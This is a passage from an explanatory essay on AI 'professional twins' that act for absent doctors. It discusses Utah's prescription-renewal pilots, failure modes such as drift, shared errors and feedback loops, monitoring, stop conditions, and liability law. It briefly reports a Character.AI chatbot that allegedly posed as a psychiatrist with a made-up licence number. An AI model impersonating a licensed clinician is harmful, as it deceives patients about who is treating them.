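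This is a good answer to the call for *immediate* suspension, because in phase 1 the patient still gets a physician's decision. But it doesn't settle the board's main objection, to renewals that no clinician has assessed. The purpose of the pilot is to find out whether the state can allow those.

In its memorandum two weeks later, the office addressed this objection more directly. It argued that ordinary renewals often get much less attention than the board implied in its letter. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met. In an emergency, Utah also lets a pharmacist supply another 30 days of a drug without the prescriber's authorisation, if the drug isn't a controlled substance and the pharmacy has the prescription on file. The Saturday patient might therefore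 get his tablets without his doctor or an AI.

I think both sides are partly right. The board compares the AI with a careful doctor, while the office compares it with a busy one. The office's comparison is more relevant for patients who would otherwise get a quick approval from a queue, but not for patients whose doctor would have noticed a problem. The memorandum also concedes that a patient's history matters most in long-term treatment, which Doctronic's system handles, and that a pharmacist or emergency doctor can at least see the patient.

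### Giving the system more to go on

The office considered three ways to deal with the missing medical records. It could require Doctronic to obtain each patient's record or give the patient a free telehealth appointment, encourage patients to accept one of these, or change nothing. It recommended encouraging patients. On the first or second visit, the system would have to suggest retrieving the record or booking the appointment, and a patient who declined would have to give a reason.

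Critics of a strict requirement could argue that it would exclude some of the people who most need the service. The memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so they may have no useful record to retrieve. But they could still take the free appointment. The requirement would therefore mainly exclude people who refuse both record retrieval and the appointment. It's not obvious that the system should renew a long-term drug for someone whose record it hasn't seen and who won't speak to a clinician.

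For the riskier drugs, the office proposed firmer conditions:

| Drug | Proposed condition |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat | Remove it from the list |
| Two blood thinners and clopidogrel, which prevents clots | Ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures before every refill, and escalate after any "yes". Require current blood tests, a physician visit at about 90 days and a review twice a year |
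| Prednisone, a steroid, for long-term use | Require a physician visit at 60 days and then every three months |
| Chlorthalidone, for blood pressure | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at 90 days |

These conditions largely address Smith's concern about blood thinners, because a patient with a bleeding ulcer may well report a symptom, and a patient without symptoms would still see a physician after about three months. They also show that the original list was too permissive, even though several clinicians had reviewed it. The office's FAQ confirms that Doctronic can no longer renew flecainide or butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets. The memorandum also proposed removing a clause that denied liability for malpractice from the company's terms of service.

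### Stricter rules for later pilots

Utah's next agreement was with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants for patients who already take them. It can't renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, and it must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, pregnancy or signs of mania. Unlike Doctronic's agreement, Legion's has pass marks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the AI to reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements and then at most nine.

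Doctronic's early results would have failed the first of these tests, even on the lenient 97% measure. But if two careful psychiatrists would disagree on 5% of requests, a good system can pass a very high agreement threshold only if the reviewers approve some decisions they would not have made themselves. The threshold may then push reviewers who work for the company to stop objecting. A limit on serious errors, judged by outside reviewers, would be harder to meet this way.

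In October 2026 the state announced three more pilots. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that all three could eventually provide care plans or medicines without human review. August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercises for women. Neither had started by October 8, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026).

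The third company, Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic because its system can write a patient's first prescription. It examines an adult patient's medical details and photographs of their face, then chooses from a fixed set of creams and other topical acne treatments. It can't prescribe tablets or treat severe acne. A wrong acne cream will usually do less harm than a wrongly renewed blood thinner. But Nolla's system has to diagnose the patient, whereas Doctronic's starts from a treatment that a clinician has already chosen.

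The Nolla pilot also has three stages. For the first 100 patients, physicians approve every prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician reviews a sample each week. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier real cases.

The state's FAQ sets out tougher conditions for this kind of pilot. Two independent physicians must review each prescription in the first stage, and the system can advance only after at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" (rules that block or escalate unsafe cases). The company must report any severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the system then goes back to full physician review. This last rule is especially useful because it reduces the system's autonomy without waiting for officials to agree that something has gone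 wrong.

Utah has also signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and several companies to test AI tools and report back, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Third parties will run clinical and technical checks on new proposals, and the licensing board now has a working group that meets regularly with the AI office.

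### Doctronic's status and the FDA

Doctronic's system has moved more slowly than its agreement might suggest. Fierce Healthcare reported that it was still in phase 1 seven months after launch. Its first 12-month term ended in October 2026, and any continuation needs a new decision, according to the office's FAQ. The FAQ lists neither an extension nor a move to phase 2. The public results therefore cover only renewals that a physician had to approve, and there is still no evidence from Utah about how safely the system prescribes without that check.

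Whether these systems need federal approval is also unresolved. The FDA regulates medical devices, including some software, while states regulate who may practise medicine. Doctronic regards its AI as part of medical practice, and its executives would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer whether they had asked the FDA for permission. In January the agency declined to take a position and said the matter was outside its purview, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. By July it was saying it had not authorised any AI chatbot but wanted to encourage innovation.

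Utah can waive only its own rules, so it can't settle whether an AI that renews prescriptions is a medical device under federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot raises that question, as well as whether the system needed FDA review before the pilot started. If the FDA eventually decides that such systems are devices, the companies may have to seek its authorisation even if they have kept to their agreements with Utah.

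## What can go wrong while the human is away, and who would notice?

Nobody seems to have published a record of what a professional twin got wrong while the human it models was away. Utah's results aren't such a record, because a physician approved every renewal before it went out. The best evidence comes from other kinds of medical AI, mainly models that predict which patients will get worse and software that finds abnormalities in images. A twin would probably fail in many of the same ways, though not necessarily as often.

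### New patients, drugs and local practice

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a system learned from and the cases it now handles. Suppose the family doctor's practice starts treating nursing home residents. Her twin learned mostly from patients aged 40 to 70, and a dose that suits them can make a frail 88-year-old faint.

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) measured shifts in the data used by a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die within two weeks. The study used records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. Models trained at academic hospitals also worked at community hospitals, but not the other way round. At one hospital, the number of BNP tests (a blood test for heart failure) changed. Among patients with diseases of the nervous system, the model's score for ranking patients by risk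 then fell by 0.26, just over half the gap between perfect ranking and guessing. Yet when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for heart damage, the researchers detected no shift. Staff would have struggled to guess which of these changes mattered.

This is worse when the doctor is away because nobody sees the patient. A doctor who sees the 88-year-old steady herself on the furniture may lower the dose, whatever the record suggests, but on Saturday the twin has only the record to go on.

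### A twin that falls behind its doctor

A twin can also become outdated even if the patients stay the same. Suppose the doctor's records contain 500 decisions about patients with an overdue kidney test, and she renewed for 70% of them. Then she reads a new trial and starts asking every such patient for the test. After 100 more decisions, the records show 350 renewals out of 600, or 58%, so a twin retrained on all of them still renews. It would switch only after more than 200 new decisions, which would take more than 20 months at ten a month.

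Delegation slows this further, because she never decides the requests the twin handles. Giving recent decisions more weight would help, but writing the new rule down herself and having the software enforce it from the same day would be quicker.

*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) cites extensive studies in which most clinical AI models became substantially less effective within years of deployment, partly because clinical practice and diagnostic criteria changed. Those models predict outcomes, so we can't infer from their decline how quickly a twin stops matching its doctor. The doctor is poorly placed to notice the mismatch. A colleague covering for her might mention that he still renews without a test, and she could tell him about the trial, but she doesn't see the twin's outdated decisions until she reviews them.

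### One error in every copy

Suppose researchers discover a dangerous drug interaction, and each of 500 doctors has an independent 2% chance of overlooking it. About ten of them will prescribe the combination. If all 500 doctors use the same twin, and it has a 2% chance of missing the interaction, the expected number of mistakes is still ten. But there is now a 98% chance that none of them makes the mistake and a 2% chance that all 500 do.

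*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising this worry in 2021. When institutions share a model, they make the same errors and lose the benefit of having several decision-makers. A patient who seeks a second opinion from another practice using the model gets the same mistake. A pharmacist is also less likely to question a prescription that looks like every other one that weekend.

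Twins of different experts may not be independent either. Mao's sleep agent draws on Ant's medical model as well as on Mao, and if the company's other avatars do the same, a gap in that model could affect all of them. Buying a twin from a different company only partly solves the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes.

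Some philosophers, writing about decisions such as hiring and lending, doubt that using a single algorithm raises the risk of shutting the same people out everywhere (*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, 2026). A shared twin is also easier to correct, because one fix reaches all 500 practices, whereas somebody would have to find and tell each of the ten mistaken doctors. But somebody has to notice the error first, and few people are looking on a weekend when 500 doctors are off duty.

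### When the twin's decisions become evidence

The twin's decisions also enter the patients' records. If the records don't show who made each decision, later twins will learn from the twin's decisions as if human experts had made them.

Suppose doctors in one region get 1,000 prescription renewal requests a year from patients with an overdue kidney test. Every year, they renew 60% and ask for the test in the other 40%. A twin trained on their records picks the more common action, so it renews every prescription it handles. Each year it takes over another quarter of the requests.

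| Year | Requests doctors decide | Requests the twin decides | Renewals in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 60% |
| 2 | 750 | 250 | 70% |
| 3 | 500 | 500 | 80% |
| 4 | 250 | 750 | 90% |

In year 4, for example, the doctors renew 150 prescriptions and the twin renews 750. A new twin trained on that year's records returns "renew, 90%", although no doctor has changed her mind and there is no new medical evidence about kidneys. If a practice has its twin ask a human whenever its confidence is below 85%, a twin trained on year 1 would ask about all of these patients, while one trained on year 4 would ask about none.

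*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studied this process in image classification and language models. Systems tended to be more stable when they chose each action about as often as it occurred in the data. In the example, a twin that renewed for a random 60% would keep the records at 60%, but chance would again determine who had the test.

The loop can preserve outright faults too. Suppose doctors ask 90% of patients on a certain drug for a test, but a software fault makes the twin renew the prescription for all of them. Once the twin handles 45% of the requests, just over half of the recorded decisions are renewals. A twin retrained on those records will learn to renew, even if somebody has repaired the original fault. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes the end point as a model that predicts its own outputs instead of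 what it was built to predict. The study found that various learning techniques could not cope with labels corrupted in this way.

Outcomes can mislead in the same way. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example about ECMO, the machine that supports failing hearts and lungs. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO below 10%, so the patient goes without it and dies. After retraining on such deaths, the model predicts 0%. ECMO may have improved enough to save these patients, but the hospital never finds out because it doesn't give them ECMO.

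In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write reports on 9,781 chest X-rays, then trained each later generation on the real images and only the previous generation's reports. Over four generations, the share of reports that gave false reassurance about an X-ray with a serious abnormality rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. In the team's other experiments, adding more AI-written data didn't prevent the decline, but mixing in human data reduced it. The direction of the result is more trustworthy than the exact figures, because the model's detection of collapsed lungs fell sharply in one analysis, while in another it reported them in 95% of images. The main test was also extreme, because no new human reports were added at any stage.

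Evidence from a working hospital suggests a milder problem. CHARTwatch, at St Michael's Hospital in Toronto, warns staff when a patient on a ward is likely to deteriorate. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) combined a study of 100 alerts with simulated retraining. It estimated that each retraining on contaminated data would change the model's ranking score by less than 2%, though the losses would add up. But an alert only prompts a human, and CHARTwatch's alerts seem to have prevented harm in roughly one case in ten. A delegate's decision enters the record every time, so I expect it to contaminate the data faster.

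The practice can largely avoid the loop by recording who made each decision and training new twins only on decisions that humans made without seeing the twin's answer. It should also keep its old human decisions. *Who's afraid of synthetic data?*, which discusses twins of patients, reports that models tend to collapse when synthetic data replace real data but can stay stable when the real data remain. It recommends setting aside some real examples and never training on them.

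### What the doctor finds on Monday

Suppose the twin handled 200 requests over a long weekend. At three minutes each, checking them all would take the doctor ten hours, and some patients would already have taken the tablets.

Decisions that depend on each other are harder to check. On Friday evening the twin reads a warfarin patient's blood test, on Saturday it raises his dose, and on Sunday it answers his question about a nosebleed. If it misread Friday's test, both later decisions rest on the mistake. If the doctor had reviewed the test on Saturday morning, she could have caught the mistake before the twin raised the dose.

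A decision log makes it much easier to reconstruct what happened. For each request, it should store the information the twin had at that moment, its software version, the probabilities it returned, what it did and whom it told. The patient's record alone is not enough because it keeps changing, and a blood test that arrives on Sunday can make a reasonable decision made on Saturday look careless. The log should list first the decisions that the doctor can still reverse.

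### How much does a 10% review miss?

Most practices will not check everything. In the last phase of Utah's agreement with Doctronic, for example, physicians review only 5% to 10% of renewals. Suppose a twin makes 1,000 renewals a month and 1% of them are bad. Physicians who review a random 10% will, on average, find one of the ten bad renewals and miss nine. There is about a 35% chance that they find none (0.9¹⁰), and the practice may then conclude that there is no problem.

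If a reviewer checks a random 10% of decisions, the twin will have made ten bad decisions on average by the time the reviewer sees the first, whatever the error rate. This takes about 200 decisions if 5% are bad and about 10,000 if 0.1% are bad.

Targeted sampling does better if the practice knows where errors are likely. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 renewals involve a risky drug, a new patient or an unusual measurement, and six of the ten bad decisions are among them.

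| Renewals reviewed | Bad decisions found, on average | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| All 100 risky ones | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 80 of the risky ones and 20 of the others | 4.9 | 5.1 |

I would choose the third option. If the practice reviews only the cases it thinks are risky, it will never discover that the twin has begun to mishandle an ordinary tablet. Reviewing the 20 other cases turns up few errors in any one month, but over a year it tests whether the practice is right about where the risks are.

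These figures again assume that the reviewer notices every bad decision. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced readers rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The fake AI was wrong far more often than real products are, so the effect may be smaller in practice. Still, the reviewer should write down her own decision before she sees the twin's.

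### Alarms, outcomes and a way to stop

Without a plan, people tend to discover failures by luck. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewed 21 experts and found no example of well-resourced, structured monitoring, even at large academic centres. One interviewee had worked at an institution where a laboratory computer system produced wrong results for six months. Staff found out only because a researcher thought the data made no sense. Discussing the sepsis model that missed two thirds of cases, Sánchez argues that clinicians can't judge how well a model works across a hospital because they see alerts one patient at a time.

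Software can look for patterns that no individual would see. The simplest alarm goes off when a case is unlike the training data, for example because it involves a new drug. Another tracks how often the twin makes each decision. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes studies that use CUSUM charts, which add up small departures from the normal rate.

Suppose the twin normally asks for a kidney test in 20 of every 100 weekend requests, and this falls to 12 after the laboratory changes its forms. One weekend with 12 could be chance. The chart keeps a running total, which never goes below zero:

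new total = old total + (20 − tests requested this weekend) − 2

Subtracting 2 stops ordinary fluctuations from building up. At 12 tests a weekend, the total rises by 6 each time and passes an alarm level of 16 on the third weekend. By then about 24 patients have missed a test, far fewer than would miss one in six months. A lower alarm level would spare some of them a missed test but cause more false alarms.

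Both alarms can go off before patients get better or worse. Subasri and colleagues tested a more elaborate alarm on past records, comparing their model's outputs over rolling 14-day periods. It detected a shift in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, and updating the model in response to such alarms improved its performance during the pandemic. But *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a study of chest X-ray monitoring, warns that a detectable change may be harmless and that a model can fail while its outputs remain stable. If the twin wrongly renews for ten frail patients and wrongly refuses ten healthy ones, its overall renewal rate stays the same. The practice should therefore also chart the rates for each drug and age group.

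Tracking outcomes is the most direct check, but it is slow, and it can make good decisions look mistaken. Suppose the twin sends patients with early signs of kidney trouble for tests, and doctors treat them in time. Few of these patients develop kidney failure, so the tests seem unnecessary. Balcarcel and colleagues describe such models as victims of their own success. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, likewise identify a system's effect on its surroundings as a major source of bias in evaluating it. One remedy is to send a random tenth of requests to a human instead of the twin and compare the outcomes of the two groups.

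An alarm at two in the morning does not help if it only emails the absent doctor. The delegate therefore needs a *stop condition*, which automatically takes away its power to act. It might stop after one confirmed serious error, after a CUSUM alarm, or after 50 renewals that nobody has reviewed. The last rule would limit even a completely broken twin to 50 bad renewals before a human looked. Stopping must also be safe for waiting patients, so the software should pass their requests to the colleague on call and tell the patients it has done so.

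### Is the doctor still a capable backup?

With all of these checks, the case eventually goes to a human, who may be out of practice. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Four centres in Poland introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies done *without* AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

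Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier procedures and 22.4% of the 648 later ones. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study was observational, and the patients in the two periods differed in the proportion of women and in how many were sedated. The researchers adjusted for several differences but didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, and other differences may remain. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure barely changed.

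A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. These are the shares in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
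| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group had changed significantly between the first and last periods. However, the confidence interval for the experienced doctors allows a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other procedures, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss may be temporary. This isn't very reassuring for the family doctor, because she would work without the twin on weekdays and with it every weekend, which is closer to the Polish arrangement.

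Neither study involved a system that replaces the doctor's decision. A doctor using detection software still looks at the screen, but a delegate takes whole cases away from her, so her skills could fade faster. However, an experienced doctor who delegates only weekend renewals will still make plenty of similar decisions during the week.

The risk is greater for young doctors who have never learned to make the decisions themselves. The infectious disease specialist Zhang Wenhong said in January 2026 that he refuses to let AI into his hospital's medical record system. *Medical expert's concern about AI sparks discussion* (Wei, 2026) reports that Zhang uses AI himself and says he can tell when it is wrong. He worries that young doctors will treat its output as the standard answer and never learn to judge it. In March he called AI a "super assistant" to doctors (City News Service, *Doctor Expounds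 on Principle of AI-Enabled Diagnosis and Risks*, 2026).

Wang Xiaochuan, chief executive of the AI company Baichuan, called the worry unfounded and replied that "the growth of doctors cannot come at the expense of current patients" (Liu, 2026, *Renowned Chinese Doctor's Refusal to Integrate AI Into Medical Record System*). Wang wants AI to remind doctors of what they may have missed and to check their conclusions, so they learn from the feedback.

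Wang is right that a hospital shouldn't let patients be harmed so that trainees can practise, and his company would benefit if hospitals agreed. But his answer works only if the young doctor makes a decision for the AI to check. A delegate that handles the whole request gives her no practice or feedback. The Norwegian results don't settle the dispute, since the inexperienced doctors had already done at least 100 colonoscopies, and some did very few in the last period.

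A compromise is fairly easy for renewals. The practice could give doctors, including trainees, a random tenth of requests to decide without seeing the twin's answer, and then show them where they and the twin differed. A senior doctor would have to check the trainees' decisions before they took effect. This would give everyone regular experience of making these decisions, and would supply the comparison group for tracking outcomes and fresh human decisions for training the next twin.

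## Who answers for a decision taken in the professional's absence?

Suppose the twin renews the Saturday patient's tablets, but he has kidney disease that nobody had tested for, and by Thursday he is in hospital. Who was allowed to make the decision, who pays for the harm, and who owes him an explanation? For an ordinary prescription, the first answer to all three questions is the doctor who signed it. When a twin decides instead, the law may have allowed only a doctor to make the decision, a hospital may have to pay, and nobody may be able to explain the decision.

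### The covering colleague and the standing order

Doctors already have ways to go home for the weekend. A covering colleague sees the patient and decides in her own name. A *standing order* is a written instruction that lets a nurse or pharmacist give a particular treatment to any patient who meets set criteria, without asking the doctor each time. The details vary between countries, but the usual pattern is roughly this:

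| | Covering colleague | Standing order | Professional twin acting as a delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the patient | The colleague | A nurse or pharmacist | The software |
| Who can lose a licence | The colleague | The doctor, nurse or pharmacist | Only the absent doctor |
| Can the doctor read the criteria in advance? | No, but she knows how colleagues train | Yes | Only the limits that somebody wrote down |
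| Who can explain the decision | The colleague | The nurse or pharmacist, using the order | Whoever can interpret the log |

Like the colleague, a twin handles cases that no rule spells out, and like the standing order, it was authorised by the doctor in advance. But the colleague can refuse a case that worries her, and a patient can complain about her to a licensing board. A standing order is safe partly because everyone can read it and partly because a trained person is looking at the patient. A doctor who authorises a twin trained on several thousand of her renewals is agreeing to decisions she can't list, about patients nobody will see.

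### China reserves the decision for a doctor

Chinese law is clearest about who may decide. Cui and Xu explain that only a licensed physician can assume liability for a medical decision. An AI agent can't hold a licence because it isn't a legal person. For online care, the National Health Commission (国家卫生健康委) notice *关于印发互联网诊疗监管细则（试行）的通知* (2022) requires doctors to prove their identity before they see a patient, and bars AI software and other people from posing as them or replacing them. The treating doctor must write each prescription personally, and AI may not generate one.

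The twin's Saturday renewal would therefore be unlawful in China, even with the doctor's consent. A colleague who logged in as the doctor would break the same rule. But the colleague could treat the patient under her own name, which the twin can't do.

In November 2025, the commission and four other authorities published guidelines that encourage much wider use of AI. The authorities want AI assistance with diagnosis and treatment to be available in nearly all primary-level institutions, including village clinics, by 2030, according to Xinhua's *Chinese authorities call for broader AI application in health sector* (2025). Cui and Xu report that the guidelines still give human doctors the final say. Chambers' *Digital Healthcare 2026* (2026), a legal guide written by a Chinese law firm, says that AI may suggest options and draft text, but a licensed physician must make the final decision and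 the medical record must contain traceable evidence of it. For diagnosis and prescribing, this requirement limits a twin to rung 2 of the ladder of autonomy, where a human approves every action.

The physician is responsible for the decision, but the hospital or clinic that treats the patient is usually the first to pay. According to Chambers, it generally bears primary civil liability and can seek reimbursement from the software's maker if the product was defective. It can't use a contract to escape its professional liability to patients, but it can agree with the supplier on how to share the cost.

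How a court would divide that cost is unclear. Chambers reports no authoritative precedent for cases where AI assisted a clinician, and 姚 finds no detailed rules for splitting liability between doctor, institution and technology company. The authorities are discussing reforms to malpractice law that would cover this.

### What the European Union means by oversight

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems but doesn't reserve medical decisions for doctors, since member states decide who may prescribe. Article 14 requires the makers of these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for a tendency to trust it too much, override or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign this oversight to someone with the right competence, training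 and authority.

These duties don't generally require a human to approve each decision. A delegate on rung 4, where a human reviews only a sample, could perhaps comply if a competent person were monitoring it and could stop it at any time. The off-duty doctor is poorly placed to oversee it because she won't check its decisions until Monday. The colleague on call could oversee it, but only if she has time to check its decisions and knows how to switch it off.

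The duties don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that it left the human-oversight duties for stand-alone systems unchanged but delayed them by 16 months. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

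- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in regulated products

Software that prescribes would probably count as a medical device, so the 2028 date more likely applies to the renewal twin. A twin that screened job applicants in a recruiter's place would probably have to comply by December 2027.

The EU did not delay the general duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, and that duty has applied since 2 August 2026. A patient is therefore entitled to know that he is talking to software, but for the first two years the Act will not require that anyone be able to stop it. Existing medical device law still applies in the meantime.

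### Licences and devices in the United States

American states license doctors, and so far they have applied this power to AI mostly in cases where software claimed to be a doctor. Athni (2026), in *Regulating AI Chatbot Impersonations of Medical Professionals*, describes Pennsylvania's May 2026 case against Character.AI, a platform where users create their own chatbots. One chatbot, "Emilie", allegedly claimed to be a psychiatrist and gave a made-up Pennsylvania licence number. The state relied on its existing licensing law, which forbids people to falsely present themselves as licensed and lets a court stop unlawful practice before any patient is harmed.

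The family doctor's licence does not cover her twin. If the twin signs its messages with her name and "MD", a patient could reasonably think she wrote them. California's AB 489 bars AI systems from using such letters and from falsely implying that a user is dealing with a licensed clinician. Texas requires disclosure when AI is used in diagnosis or treatment.

These laws mainly govern how the software is labelled. They don't settle whether an honestly labelled delegate may renew a prescription, which is why Utah had to promise not to enforce some of its rules. The state laws may also not last. Athni notes that a bill in Congress would ban AI from impersonating licensed professionals nationally, and that the executive branch has ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws it considers too obstructive.

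Federal medical device rules may also apply. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts certain software that advises health professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A twin that only advises the on-call colleague might qualify. A delegate probably would not, because it acts without a professional's review. Without the exemption, it would need FDA authorisation unless the agency treated its work as medical practice.

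Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, reports that the FDA issued a discussion paper in August 2026 in which it considers assessing devices with generative AI much as physicians are assessed. The paper doesn't change the rules. Supervised practice followed by more independence would suit a delegate fairly well. Exams would suit it less, because a doctor who passes difficult exams can almost certainly read a blood pressure from an unfamiliar form, but the kidney model in Toronto failed because the image format changed.

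### Who should pay?

Owens reports that US policymakers have barely addressed who would be liable for AI errors. Liability matters because whoever pays for an error has the strongest reason to prevent the next one.

For example, suppose a twin and its copies handle 20,000 renewals a year, and one in 10,000 causes serious harm that costs $400,000 to compensate. Compensation would total $800,000 a year, or $40 per renewal. A better check for drug interactions would cost $2 per renewal and halve the harm, saving $20 per renewal in compensation. A maker that had to pay compensation would add the check. If the doctor had to pay instead, the maker would have less reason to add it, and she couldn't add it herself.

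If the maker had to pay for everything instead, the practice would have less reason to record which patients are frail or to review renewals on time. So it makes sense to divide the cost by what each party controls. The maker would pay for faults in the software, and the practice for bad records, missed reviews and limits that were too loose. The doctor would be responsible for the authority she gave, but not for a software update that nobody told her about.

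The patient shouldn't have to work out who was at fault. China's arrangement spares him this, because the hospital pays first and then seeks reimbursement. But the hospital gets its money back only if the maker can pay. If one fault affects 500 practices in the same weekend, a small maker may go bankrupt when all their claims arrive together. A practice should therefore check the maker's insurance before relying on a promise of reimbursement.

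### Must a doctor own the decision?

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, published a framework with the Digital Medicine Society in August 2026. According to the framework, AI will change individual tasks, but physicians' main responsibilities will stay much the same. Owens lists these as human connection, clinical judgement and responsible stewardship of technology. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told Owens that physicians "have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department.

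The example of chest pain supports the AMA's position well, but it is a poor basis for judging repeat prescriptions. Doctors also have an interest in remaining necessary, though they may still be right.

That same week, the journal *JAMA* published an opinion piece by Zeke Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and others. They argue that generative AI already rivals or beats doctors at five tasks, including diagnosis, prescribing and managing chronic disease, and that keeping a human in the loop may make care worse. They expect autonomous AI that is better than doctors to be ready for some medical work by 2030. If they are right, requiring a doctor to approve everything will eventually harm patients. But they also say policymakers urgently need to work out liability and regulation, so even strong supporters of autonomy don't think accuracy settles who is responsible.

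Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). Their concern is with choosing a treatment, which means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept. Good medicine often departs from the technically correct answer, and somebody must take responsibility when it does. They think a clinician who will be held responsible, and who expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose".

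This argument doesn't depend on AI being inaccurate, so better test scores can't refute it. It is strongest for decisions like whether a frail patient should have surgery, and weaker for renewing a stable prescription, where the patient accepted the main risks years ago and mostly needs someone to notice if anything has changed. A personal stake is only one way to get careful decisions, and it doesn't always work. A tired doctor who approves forty renewals in a row may not have thought about any of them, despite being accountable for them all.

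Parsons and Rodman anticipate part of this objection by saying that a clinician really owns a decision only if she still reasons about it. This condition rules out nominal approval as well as full delegation. It is less clear whether it also rules out standing orders, because a doctor who writes one is responsible for the result and reasons in advance about a kind of patient, but doesn't reason about the individual.

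Supporters of autonomy also point to patients who have no doctor to wait for. 姚 quotes Fan Haining, a liver surgeon who runs a hospital in Qinghai, on the Tibetan plateau. Some of Fan's patients are herders who ride motorcycles for more than ten hours in winter to reach the clinic. For them, the alternative to software may be a dangerous journey or no care.

This is a strong argument for giving people access to AI, but Fan's example supports only limited autonomy. The herders ask an avatar on Ant's app about minor problems, and Ant says these avatars don't treat anyone. Cui and Xu also report that Wong Tien Yin, dean of Tsinghua's medical school, warned that underserved patients who turn to AI often get advice without the clinical oversight that would make it safe. If a delegate treats a herder wrongly, the doctor who could correct the mistake is ten hours away. The case for a delegate is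 strongest where help is slow but available, so that a patient can get tablets today and see a nurse next week.

### Speaking for someone and acting for them

In their May 2026 paper on twins of knowledge workers, Andersson and Elmqvist set a different limit. Their "twin agent" stands in for an absent colleague by relaying her knowledge, perspective and way of reasoning, but it must never impersonate her or take actions on her behalf. An engineer wants the twin of an engine to be as exact as possible, but Andersson and Elmqvist consider a twin agent a failure if it passes for the person.

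The paper's main argument is about trust. People learn when to rely on a system by finding out when it was wrong, but a twin's account of what someone thinks is difficult to check, so Andersson and Elmqvist suspect that a colleague can never learn where the twin is reliable. This suspicion came from their own design discussions, not an experiment. Their definition includes the ban on acting, which they don't defend separately.

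We can test the ban against a delegate with narrow, written authority. Before she leaves on Friday, the doctor signs this instruction:

- Renew any of three named blood pressure drugs, at the same dose, for up to 30 days.
- Do so only for adults who are not pregnant, have had a normal kidney test in the past year and report no new symptoms.
- Pass everything else to the colleague on call.

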